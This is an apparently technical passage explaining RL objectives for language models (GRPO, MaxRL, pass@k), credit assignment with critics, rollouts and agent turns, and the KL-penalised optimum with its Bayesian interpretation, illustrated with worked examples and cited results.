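With γ = 1 and a reward of 0 or 1, the expected return on a question is the probability p that a sampled response is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the standard objective of RLVR as the average of p over all questions. Popular algorithms often maximise a slightly different quantity.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, examine algorithms that sample several responses, assign each a weight (the advantage) and raise or lower its log-probability accordingly. They show that the average update for a question is the gradient of some increasing function h(p), and that the choice of weights determines h. The plain policy gradient gives h(p) = p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for rewards of 0 and 1, so its average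 update is

∇p / √( p(1 − p) )

This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. (The calculation leaves out clipping and GRPO's division by response length.)

The slope of h shows how much a small gain in p counts. The slope is 1/√(0.02 × 0.98) = 7.1 for a question that the model solves 2 per cent of the time, and 1/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 2 for one that it solves half the time. GRPO therefore gives the hard question 3.6 times as much weight. Raising the hard question from 2 to 7 per cent would add 0.25 to GRPO's objective, while raising the other from 50 to 60 per cent would add 0.20, even though it would improve average accuracy more.

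The arcsine is the limit for very large groups. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups, where the effect is much weaker. The ratio is about 1.4 with eight responses per question and about 3 with 64. A group of eight contains no correct response 85 per cent of the time when p is 0.02, and the group's size also limits the advantage a single success can receive.

The extra weight doesn't necessarily produce a larger update, because p responds weakly to training when successes are rare. If one parameter controls each question, as in the running example, the gradient of p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 for the hard question and 0.25 for the half-solved one. Multiplying by the large-group weights gives updates of 0.14 and 0.5, so GRPO still makes the larger update on the half-solved question.

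*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) separates the weights GRPO gives to correct and incorrect responses. If p is the probability of a correct response, a correct response gets √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.02 these weights are +7 and −0.14, so training mostly reinforces the rare correct responses. At p = 0.98 they are +0.14 and −7, so it mostly suppresses the rare mistakes. GRPO gives the same weight to a question the model almost always answers correctly as to one it almost always gets wrong.

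### Log-likelihood and pass@k

Another common method samples several responses, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. Davis and Recht show that its objective is close to log p, whose slope is 1/p, so it favours hard questions more strongly than GRPO does.

Tajwar and colleagues develop this objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They start from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The gradient of log p is a weighted sum of pass@k gradients:

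∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. MaxRL keeps only as many terms as the number of sampled responses allows, so more samples bring its objective closer to log p, whereas with the ordinary policy gradient they only reduce the noise in the gradient estimate.

The change to the code is small. MaxRL subtracts the group mean, as GRPO does, but divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation. In the earlier example with 2 of 8 responses correct, each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3 and each incorrect one gets −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO.

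Training can also maximise pass@k for one chosen k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends this to rewards other than 0 and 1 by maximising the expected highest reward among k responses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average to zero, to make this training more stable. The table compares the weight that each objective gives to a small gain in p.

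| Objective | Function of p | Weight at 2% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large group | 2 arcsin √p | 7.1 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Log-likelihood | log p | 50 | 2 | 1.02 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | Approximation to log p | 13.8 | 2 | 1.02 |
| Pass@8 | 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | 6.9 | 0.06 | Practically 0 |

Training to maximise pass@8 puts almost no weight on improving at a question that the model already solves half the time, because eight attempts nearly always include a success. That makes sense if a verifier will pick the best of eight responses once the model is deployed, but it does little for a user who sees only one.

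Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. All of them increase with p, so the same policy is best for a single question whichever function is used. If the model can learn to solve every question, a policy that always answers correctly is also best for the whole dataset under every function. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. They add that log p is a maximum-likelihood objective in the usual sense only when a question has one correct response. Tajwar and colleagues meet this condition in mathematics by treating the final answer as the output and the reasoning as a hidden variable. It is harder to meet in programming, where many programs pass the tests.

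The objectives can still lead to different models, because real training stops long before every question is solved. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when each model had a single attempt per problem. In seven of eight comparisons, it also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL models to get the same result.

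In a smaller experiment, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes, while MaxRL learned more slowly, overtook them after about 30 and kept improving. These results come from on-policy training with pass-or-fail rewards, and they leave extending MaxRL to off-policy training and multi-turn tasks for future work.

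### Agents with rewards along the way

An agent's environment can often measure progress before the task is finished, and the return then becomes a sum of several rewards. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on AppWorld, where tests of the final state decide whether a task is complete. It runs the same tests after every turn and gives a reward of 0.5 times the change in the share of tests passed. Completing the task adds a reward of 1 at the end.

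In one example, a user wants a wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms, "Gym" and "Work", switched off. An agent reads the list, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off "Gym" and then declares the task complete. It has passed two of the three tests.

| Turn | Tests passed | Reward | Return from this turn on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Move the alarm | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
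| Switch off "Gym" | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Declare completion | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With only a final reward, every turn would have had a return of 0. The progress rewards also distinguish this attempt from one that reads the list and gives up. A turn that breaks something the agent had fixed gets a negative reward.

The changes in the share of tests passed add up to the final share, so the total over an attempt depends only on how many tests pass at the end. This let Ma and colleagues test whether the timing of the rewards matters. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 66.3 per cent of tasks when trained with ordinary GRPO, 65.4 per cent when the final share was added to GRPO's score, and 71.5 per cent with the full method, which also uses the return from each turn. The full method's lead over the version that adds only the final share was smaller for larger models, at 3.4 points for 9 billion parameters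 and 2.2 points for 35 billion.

Discounting did much more harm here than in the mathematics experiments. With γ = 0.95 per turn instead of 1, the completion rate fell from 71.5 to 68.5 per cent for the smallest model, from 78.2 to 68.2 for the middle one and from 78.7 to 65.1 for the largest. The two smaller models took 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns than their GRPO counterparts, and most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". At the first turn, a final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.38 in a 20-turn attempt and 0.14 in a 40-turn one, even if the task needs all 40 turns.

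These results are compatible with those of Ayoub and colleagues, who tuned γ to preserve accuracy and predicted that accuracy would fall if γ was too low. A model may also be able to cut more text safely from mathematical reasoning than from a sequence of necessary tool calls.

Progress rewards can change the objective as well. Ma and colleagues show that a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one and that the best policies stay the same if the task is solvable. Those guarantees do not extend to the ranking of imperfect policies. An agent that always passes nine tests out of ten and never finishes averages 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 points. One that finishes a quarter of its attempts and makes no progress in the rest averages 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so it has a lower expected return than the agent that never completes a task.

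## Value and credit assignment: which tokens earned the reward

Since every token in a response usually has the same return, the return gives no information about which tokens helped. Values do give this information. For an unfinished response, the value is the expected final reward if the model continues from there:

V(sₜ) = E( R | the prompt and the tokens so far )

With a pass-or-fail reward, this is the probability that the current model will go on to succeed. The same half-finished proof therefore has a higher value for a stronger model. Because each token leads to exactly one next state and earns nothing before the end, its advantage is simply the change in value:

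A(sₜ, yₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the last token, the reward R takes the place of V(sₜ₊₁).

In the running example, the value is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after the careful first token C and 0.2 after the guess G. The table treats the rest of the response as a second token that is either right or wrong. Its last column shows equal sharing, in which every token receives the final reward minus 0.5.

| Response | Share of samples | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Equal sharing, each token |
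|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, right | 40% | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| C, wrong | 10% | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| G, right | 10% | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| G, wrong | 40% | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

In the third row, the guess lowered the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, and the lucky answer then raised it from 0.2 to 1. Their advantages, −0.3 and 0.8, add up to 0.5, which is the reward minus the value of the prompt, because the intermediate value of 0.2 cancels out. Equal sharing, despite its name, gives each token the full 0.5 instead of dividing it between them.

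### Equal sharing is right on average

Equal sharing rewards the lucky guess, but these errors cancel over many samples. As in the earlier calculation with λ = 1, C's credit averages +0.3 and G's averages −0.3, which are their true advantages.

The same holds for a response of any length. The reward minus the value of the prompt equals the sum of the tokens' advantages. For any one token, earlier tokens' advantages are already fixed by the time it is sampled, so they act as a baseline. Later tokens' advantages average zero, which leaves only the token's own advantage. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use this to explain why the final reward can replace per-token advantages. They also show that the cancellation fails once an algorithm clips the importance ratios. Even adding a constant to every reward then changes the average update.

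Equal sharing makes credit noisy. C's credit has a variance of 0.25 − 0.3² = 0.16, while its true advantage is always 0.3. With true advantages, every sample in the running example would push θ by +0.15, including the lucky guesses that push it the wrong way under equal sharing.

The noise is a bigger problem for tokens with small effects. Suppose a token raises the chance of success by 0.01. Its credit is still about +0.5 or −0.5 in each sample, so after 10,000 samples the average has a standard error of 0.005, half the size of the effect. Long responses contain many such tokens, and the same prefix rarely occurs twice in training.

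### Critics and group averages

PPO uses a critic intended to reduce this noise. The critic usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model or the reward model, with a final layer that outputs a single number. At every token it predicts the final reward, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that followed. Generalised advantage estimation turns the predictions into advantages, which match those in the table if the critic is perfect and λ = 0.

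However, each sample gives the critic little information. The critic should predict 0.2 after G, but each sample's reward is either 0 or 1. GRPO avoids training a critic by using the group's average reward, an estimate of the prompt's value, at every position. This also saves the memory a critic would need, which is 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the optimiser.

The group average includes the response's own score. Han and Hu show that this does no harm on its own, although it seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action. Compared with the leave-one-out average in RLOO, it only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is now the group size. With eight responses, the factor is 7/8, which a slightly larger step size would offset. This result does not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

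Methods without critics now dominate, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. Nearly all methods use Monte Carlo credit assignment, which relies on the rewards of complete responses. Few use bootstrapping, which updates estimates partly from other estimates, although it is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

### Measuring values with fresh continuations

Copying a prefix restores its state, so the model can estimate the prefix's value without a critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) divides a solution into reasoning steps and samples nine fresh continuations from each point between them. The estimated value is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If seven of the nine do, the estimate is 0.78. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. The policy does not train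 directly on the extra continuations.

The researchers compared PPO's critic with averages over 256 continuations, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The critics in their experiments looked well trained by a standard measure, explained variance, which ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Both findings could be true if the critic had learned which problems were hard but not which steps were good. Its errors also grew as a solution went on, perhaps because later text varies more and resembles the training data less.

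The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the reference value rose to 65 per cent during training, while VinePPO's share stayed between 70 and 90 per cent. VinePPO's estimates from nine continuations can only be multiples of 1/9, none of which is within 0.05 of a true value of one half. Most prefixes therefore probably had values near 0 or 1, where nine samples are enough for an accurate estimate. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

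VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. Both methods used settings tuned for PPO and differed only in how they estimated values, so VinePPO's higher accuracy is strong evidence that better credit assignment helped.

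Solutions with more steps need more compute, though. A solution with 20 steps needs about 180 extra continuations, which takes a lot of compute when each is thousands of tokens long.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, kept the critic and investigated why it fails on long chains of reasoning. With common settings, PPO quickly shortened the model's responses, and accuracy fell. The verifier checked only the final answer, so it was unlikely to have favoured short responses.

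They traced part of the problem to starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a critic, it predicts a higher value with each token just because the text is more complete. Generalised advantage estimation adds up these spurious gains, so early tokens get inflated advantages.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to this link between position and advantage. That explanation seems incomplete, because a bonus equal for every possible token at a position would act as a baseline and cancel on average. The shortening more likely comes from such a critic overrating tokens that make a response look nearly finished.

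The other cause was λ, usually set to 0.95. When the critic's training targets use this setting, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5 per cent for each token further from the end. It is 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end and practically zero at 1,000. The critic then learns its early predictions almost entirely from its later ones, which may also be wrong.

Their method, VC-PPO, changes both settings. It first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy. During reinforcement learning, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, which trains every prediction directly on the final reward, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

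Qwen2.5-32B was trained mainly on mathematics problems. With an 8,000-token context, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems was 5.6 per cent with ordinary PPO, 35.8 with GRPO and 41.9 with VC-PPO. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9 per cent and VC-PPO 48.8. GRPO and VC-PPO scored about the same on science questions and programming, so VC-PPO's advantage was specific to mathematics.

When the policy also used λ = 1, accuracy at 8,000 tokens fell to 29.4 per cent, below GRPO. In that run, the critic's intermediate predictions cancelled out of the sum, so it served only as a baseline. VC-PPO's lead over GRPO therefore seems to depend on using the critic's predictions in place of part of the noisy final reward. Accuracy early in reinforcement learning also varied with the length of critic pretraining. It was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150, and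 the researchers suspect that the longest run overfitted.

*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added seven techniques to PPO and reported higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems than GRPO or DAPO, a later refinement of GRPO. The result shows that a method with a critic can outperform methods without one, but because some of the techniques concern exploration, it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

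### Comparing responses that pass through similar points

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about critics in *Hista and Numca*. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained a critic on its responses. At about 5,000 points in mathematical solutions, they compared the critic's predictions with the average reward over 20 continuations. Using the group average as the prediction gave a mean error of 0.164. The critic's error was 0.161 on new responses and 0.152 on ones it had trained on, so it had learned little beyond the group average.

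Part of every error comes from the reference, since an average of 20 pass-or-fail results can easily be off by 0.1. The policy was also about a twentieth the size of the one in VC-PPO. The result is therefore more a warning about small critics trained in the usual way than a contradiction of VC-PPO.

An alternative, Numca, estimates values from the responses that GRPO has already sampled. It treats responses that have written the same set of numbers so far as being in the same state. Responses almost never share an exact prefix, but different wordings of the same calculation can contain the same numbers. Suppose a problem asks for 12 × 15. If nine of ten responses that have written 12, 15 and 180 end correctly, that state has a value of 0.9. If the group average is 0.5, reaching the state gets a credit of +0.4.

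Numca cut the error to 0.136 in mathematics. On science questions, where numbers are rarer, its error was 0.217, compared with 0.215 for the group average. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 76.0 per cent on MATH-500 when trained with Numca and 74.6 per cent with GRPO alone. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 10.4 per cent with Numca and 11.3 per cent with GRPO.

Hista replaces the numbers with the language model's internal vectors. It estimates a value by averaging the rewards of sampled responses, giving more weight to those whose vectors are similar at that point. Chen and colleagues report that its estimates were more accurate than the group average in every subject they tested and needed no additional continuations.

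### Process rewards as credit

Process rewards are an imperfect source of credit because they usually estimate whether a step is correct, not whether it raised the chance of success. Copying out the question correctly has an advantage near zero, and a false start can too if the model nearly always notices it and recovers.

Much of the early evidence for process supervision concerns choosing between finished solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment in which people labelled every reasoning step to train a verifier, which improved performance by about 8 per cent compared with one trained only on final answers. This shows that step labels contain useful information, but a policy trained on step scores might not improve, because it can learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

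Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcome rewards alone needs no more data than learning from a reward at each step, up to factors polynomial in the horizon (the number of steps). The theorem requires standard data coverage, which roughly means that the data include the situations and actions that matter for a good policy. They conclude that any gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

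The polynomial factors could make a large difference in practice. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a factor equal to the square of the horizon would be a million. The theorem also concerns the amount of data needed, so it does not guarantee that PPO or GRPO will learn efficiently from that data.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as ideal process rewards, given a verifier or the ability to sample continuations. When transitions are deterministic, this works because terms cancel as in the first table, so the advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus a constant for the prompt. Maximising their sum therefore also maximises the final reward. Unlike scores for correctness, advantages give no incentive to pad a solution with easy steps, since a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged receives zero reward.

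Developers can also spread a reward model's final score over the tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this in proportion to the attention the reward model gives each token. The shares add up to the original score, and the paper argues that the best policy therefore stays the same. But attention reflects what influenced the score, and every share has the same sign as the score. So in the lucky-guess example, both G and the right answer would receive positive rewards.

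### Tree search

Tree search branches a response at chosen points and compares the continuations, so it assigns credit while also looking for better responses. The extra branches can distort training. If three continuations share one beginning, a simple sum gives them three times too much weight relative to that beginning. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by weighting each continuation by one third.

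In their test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the estimated gradient differed from a reference by 12.5 per cent without branching. With 15 extra continuations, the difference grew to 48.8 per cent for the simple sum but stayed between 12.2 and 12.6 per cent with the weights.

The weights remove the bias only if the algorithm decides where to branch before seeing what follows, whereas a useful search concentrates on places where earlier attempts did badly. For deterministic tasks, Lu and colleagues also pass the result of the best branch back to the tokens before it. In the running example with λ = 1, each first token would then receive +0.5 if any branch after it succeeded: −0.3 + 0.8 for G and +0.3 + 0.2 for C. The difference between the two tokens would disappear, and with nine branches after G, at least one reaches a right answer 87 per cent of the time. This credit makes sense only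 if training can get the model to produce the successful branch reliably.

With the same number of samples as PPO, the full method raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points across four Qwen3 models, and raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by similar amounts. The benefit therefore slightly outweighed the bias in these tests.

### Agents: dividing credit among turns and tokens

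An agent's reward must be divided twice, first among turns and then among the tokens in each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey extended to July 2026, counts 56 methods whose main purpose is credit assignment for language models: 31 deal with agents at least in part, 21 with reasoning and four with groups of agents. In one software-engineering set-up, an episode averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the reward is shared equally, a wrong command in turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible commands after it.

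Comparing two actions fairly requires running both from the same state, including the hidden files and services. Zhang proves that such comparisons estimate an action's effect without bias if everything else about the two runs follows the same rules. He also shows that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

For example, suppose a server is overloaded half the time, but the log doesn't record when. An engineer who can see the load restarts the server exactly when it is overloaded, and every job succeeds. The log fits two explanations. Restarting may always work while an overloaded server left alone fails, in which case a restart raises the success rate by 0.5 on average. Or the server may always work if left alone while a restart breaks it when it is not overloaded, in which case a restart lowers the rate by 0.5. An agent that acts only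 on its transcript can't base its actions on the unrecorded load, so this problem arises mainly when learning from logs of people or systems that had information the log omits.

In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) handle the two divisions separately with a method called FACTOR. A small value network estimates the chance of success before each turn, and the change in that estimate is the turn's credit. To train the network, they restore two points in an episode and run four continuations from each. The table applies the method to the coding task, with invented values for a successful attempt and a baseline of 0.5.

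| Turn | Value before | Value or reward after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Open the right file | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Rewrite the line | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Run the tests again | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Submit | 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 |

The credits add up to 0.5, the reward minus the baseline, whatever values the network estimates in between. If the network overestimates the value after the second turn by 0.05, that turn gets 0.05 too much credit and the next turn gets 0.05 too little, so the error shifts credit between turns without changing the total.

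To divide a turn's credit, FACTOR uses a frozen copy of the policy that also reads the environment's reply. It compares each action token's probability with and without this hindsight. Tokens that hindsight makes more likely get a larger share of the credit when it is positive and a smaller share when it is negative. The shares average to the turn's credit. In a three-token command worth +0.30, for example, the tokens might get +0.15, +0.60 and +0.15. The method also averages over each command's tokens, so a long command does not count for more than a short one. FACTOR divides credit this way only within commands, and the agent's reasoning still receives the credit of the whole episode.

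With a 7-billion-parameter model, FACTOR beat SERL, the method it builds on, by 2.2 percentage points on household tasks, 2.4 on online shopping and 4.2 on science tasks. Removing the assignment of credit to turns lowered the scores by 2.1, 1.9 and 3.5 points, respectively. Removing the division of credit among tokens lowered the shopping score by 1.6 points and the science score by 2.1, but slightly improved the household score. Crediting the right turn therefore helped more consistently than crediting the right token. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 1.25 times the training time. A longer SERL run with the same computing time as FACTOR scored 1.6 points lower on household tasks and 1.8 lower on shopping, although that comparison did not match the number of interactions.

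He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, use a simpler rule that needs no extra samples. In Sokoban, only about 4 per cent of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens stated its moves, and the rest were reasoning. Their method, ActFocus, reduces the weight of reasoning tokens and gives more weight to action tokens about which a frozen reference model is uncertain. Adding it to PPO raised the success rate in Sokoban from 26.2 to 37.5 per cent. A 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on Sudoku rose from 16.2 to 81.4 per cent.

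He and colleagues justify the rule by reporting that prompts on which the reference model was more uncertain about action tokens also had more varied rewards, with a correlation of 0.54. Uncertainty about reasoning tokens had almost no such relationship. The correlation does not show that the action tokens earned the reward. If the reasoning ends with "so I should push left", the action token "left" is almost certain to follow, so its advantage is near zero. The value changed earlier, at the reasoning tokens that determined the move. The rule's large gains may instead come from removing noisy updates to thousands of reasoning tokens.

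## Policy: the pretrained starting point and the KL penalty

A language model fits the definition of a policy exactly. Its main difference from a textbook policy is that it can already do a lot before reinforcement learning starts.

The thermostat starts with a random policy and learns a single task. It would have to learn again to keep the room at 65°F instead of 70°F, unless the target temperature were part of the state. RLHF instead starts from a pretrained model with many abilities, as Lambert notes, and the prompt specifies the task. With the same parameters, the model can translate a letter or debug a program, depending on the prompt.

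Pretraining makes it possible to learn from a single score at the end of each response. A policy that chose evenly among 128,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. The model in the running example, by contrast, is right half the time before reinforcement learning begins. The starting model also limits what reinforcement learning can find, because only sampled responses earn rewards.

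Training can also make a pretrained policy lose abilities it already has. The thermostat's reward covers everything its designers want from it, but a reward for solving mathematics problems does not fall if the model gets worse at French. The KL penalty limits such losses only indirectly, because developers measure the divergence on the training prompts. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that support this indirect protection, in which divergence on the new task's prompts explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much a model forgot of older tasks.

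### Sampling settings

The weights alone do not determine the policy. The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The software divides the logits l by a temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

π(a | s) = e^( l(a)/T ) / Σ_b e^( l(b)/T )

Suppose the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. A model trained at temperature 1 and then used at 0.5 therefore follows two different policies with the same weights, and their expected rewards can differ. Two other common settings also change the policy, by removing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

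Sampling settings such as top-p also affect the importance ratio. Suppose top-p sampling keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.9, one of which has probability 0.45. The sampler chooses that token with probability 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. If the training program ignores the cut-off, it computes 0.45, and the ratio is 0.9 instead of 1 before any update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that saves the set of permitted tokens at each position and applies it to the current policy too. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with this correction helped keep the model's language consistent during training.

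### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all responses y, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. To find the maximum, define a new policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over β, then dividing by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

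π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^( r(y)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof for whole episodes.

In the running example, let β be 0.5 and suppose that training can now change the whole response. A right answer has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by e² = 7.39 and then divided by Z. A wrong answer's probability is only divided by Z, which is 0.5 × 7.39 + 0.5 = 4.19. The chance of a right answer rises from 0.5 to 3.69/4.19 = 0.88, and the chance of starting with the careful method C rises from 0.5 to (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.1)/4.19 = 0.73. If training could change only the first token, as in earlier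 sections, C would reach 0.77, because training could not improve the responses that start with guessing.

| Policy | Chance of a right answer | KL divergence | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Optimum | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A policy that is always right scores lower than the optimum because getting the last few answers right adds more to the KL penalty than to the reward. With β = 0.1, the optimum is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time and chooses C with probability 0.80. That is the share of the reference model's right answers that began with C, so the optimum keeps the original proportions among right answers.

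### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a belief update. The reference model is the prior, the factor e^(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 and the evidence favours it by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior probability is 0.88.

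The evidence, e^(r/β), can be a literal probability only if it never exceeds 1. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses rewards that are never positive, which meets this condition, and treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a teacher accepts the model's turn. Subtracting 1 from the rewards in the example also meets it, without changing the optimal policy. The teacher then accepts every right answer and 13.5 per cent of wrong ones. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only the accepted responses would produce exactly the optimal policy, without any training.

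Korbak and colleagues see this separation as the main benefit of the Bayesian view. Developers first decide which distribution of responses they want, then choose a way to approximate it, such as reinforcement learning or filtering. For example, if a system must never swear, the target can be the reference model's distribution with all responses that contain swearing removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled.

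They also argue that reward maximisation is the wrong goal for a language model. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on the few that tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward function would not change this, because the objective does not reward variety. They cite earlier experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue that produced less fluent and more repetitive text. They attribute the success of RLHF to its penalty, because other methods that minimise a divergence work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning.

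### Does training without the penalty collapse?

The argument describes the best possible policy, and the severity of the collapse depends on the reward. A reward model gives almost every response a different score, so one response usually scores highest. A verifier gives every correct answer the same score. A mathematics problem may have an enormous number of correct solutions in different words, and a policy that varies among them still earns the maximum reward. Even a collapsed policy would have one response for each prompt, not one response overall. Korbak and colleagues concede that one best output may be enough for a translation or a summary, but add that the full distribution indicates how uncertain the model is.

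Training can still reduce variety among equally good answers. Suppose each of the four possible responses in the running example has its own logit. The average policy gradient changes each logit by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward of 0.5. The logit of the careful right answer rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and that of the lucky right answer by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, although both earn 1. The careful answer therefore becomes more than 4 times as likely as the lucky one, whereas the KL-regularised optimum would keep their ratio at 4 to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

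Runs without a penalty support part of the collapse argument. In *Lecture 10* of his course, Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, with β set to 0. Over about a million episodes the reward climbed, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, a shape he calls healthy. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, also describes dropping the penalty for reasoning, with stable gains in mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. Neither model ended up repeating one response.

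However, the diversity of responses does tend to fall. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that it kept declining without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered accuracy on the training problems. The paper concludes that a penalty helps a capable starting model generalise but can limit a weak one. This may explain why other studies disagree about the penalty.

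Entropy also falls for reasons other than the reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links the fall to the clipping threshold, off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) find that PPO's clipping raises entropy when it applies to updates with a negative advantage and lowers it when it applies to those with a positive advantage, so developers can counteract a collapse by adjusting the two limits. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that noise accumulates over long training and degrades the distribution the policy is approaching.

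A KL penalty also does not guarantee variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the regularised optimum gives every action some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But that probability can be negligible. If β = 0.05 and one response earns 1 more reward than another, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

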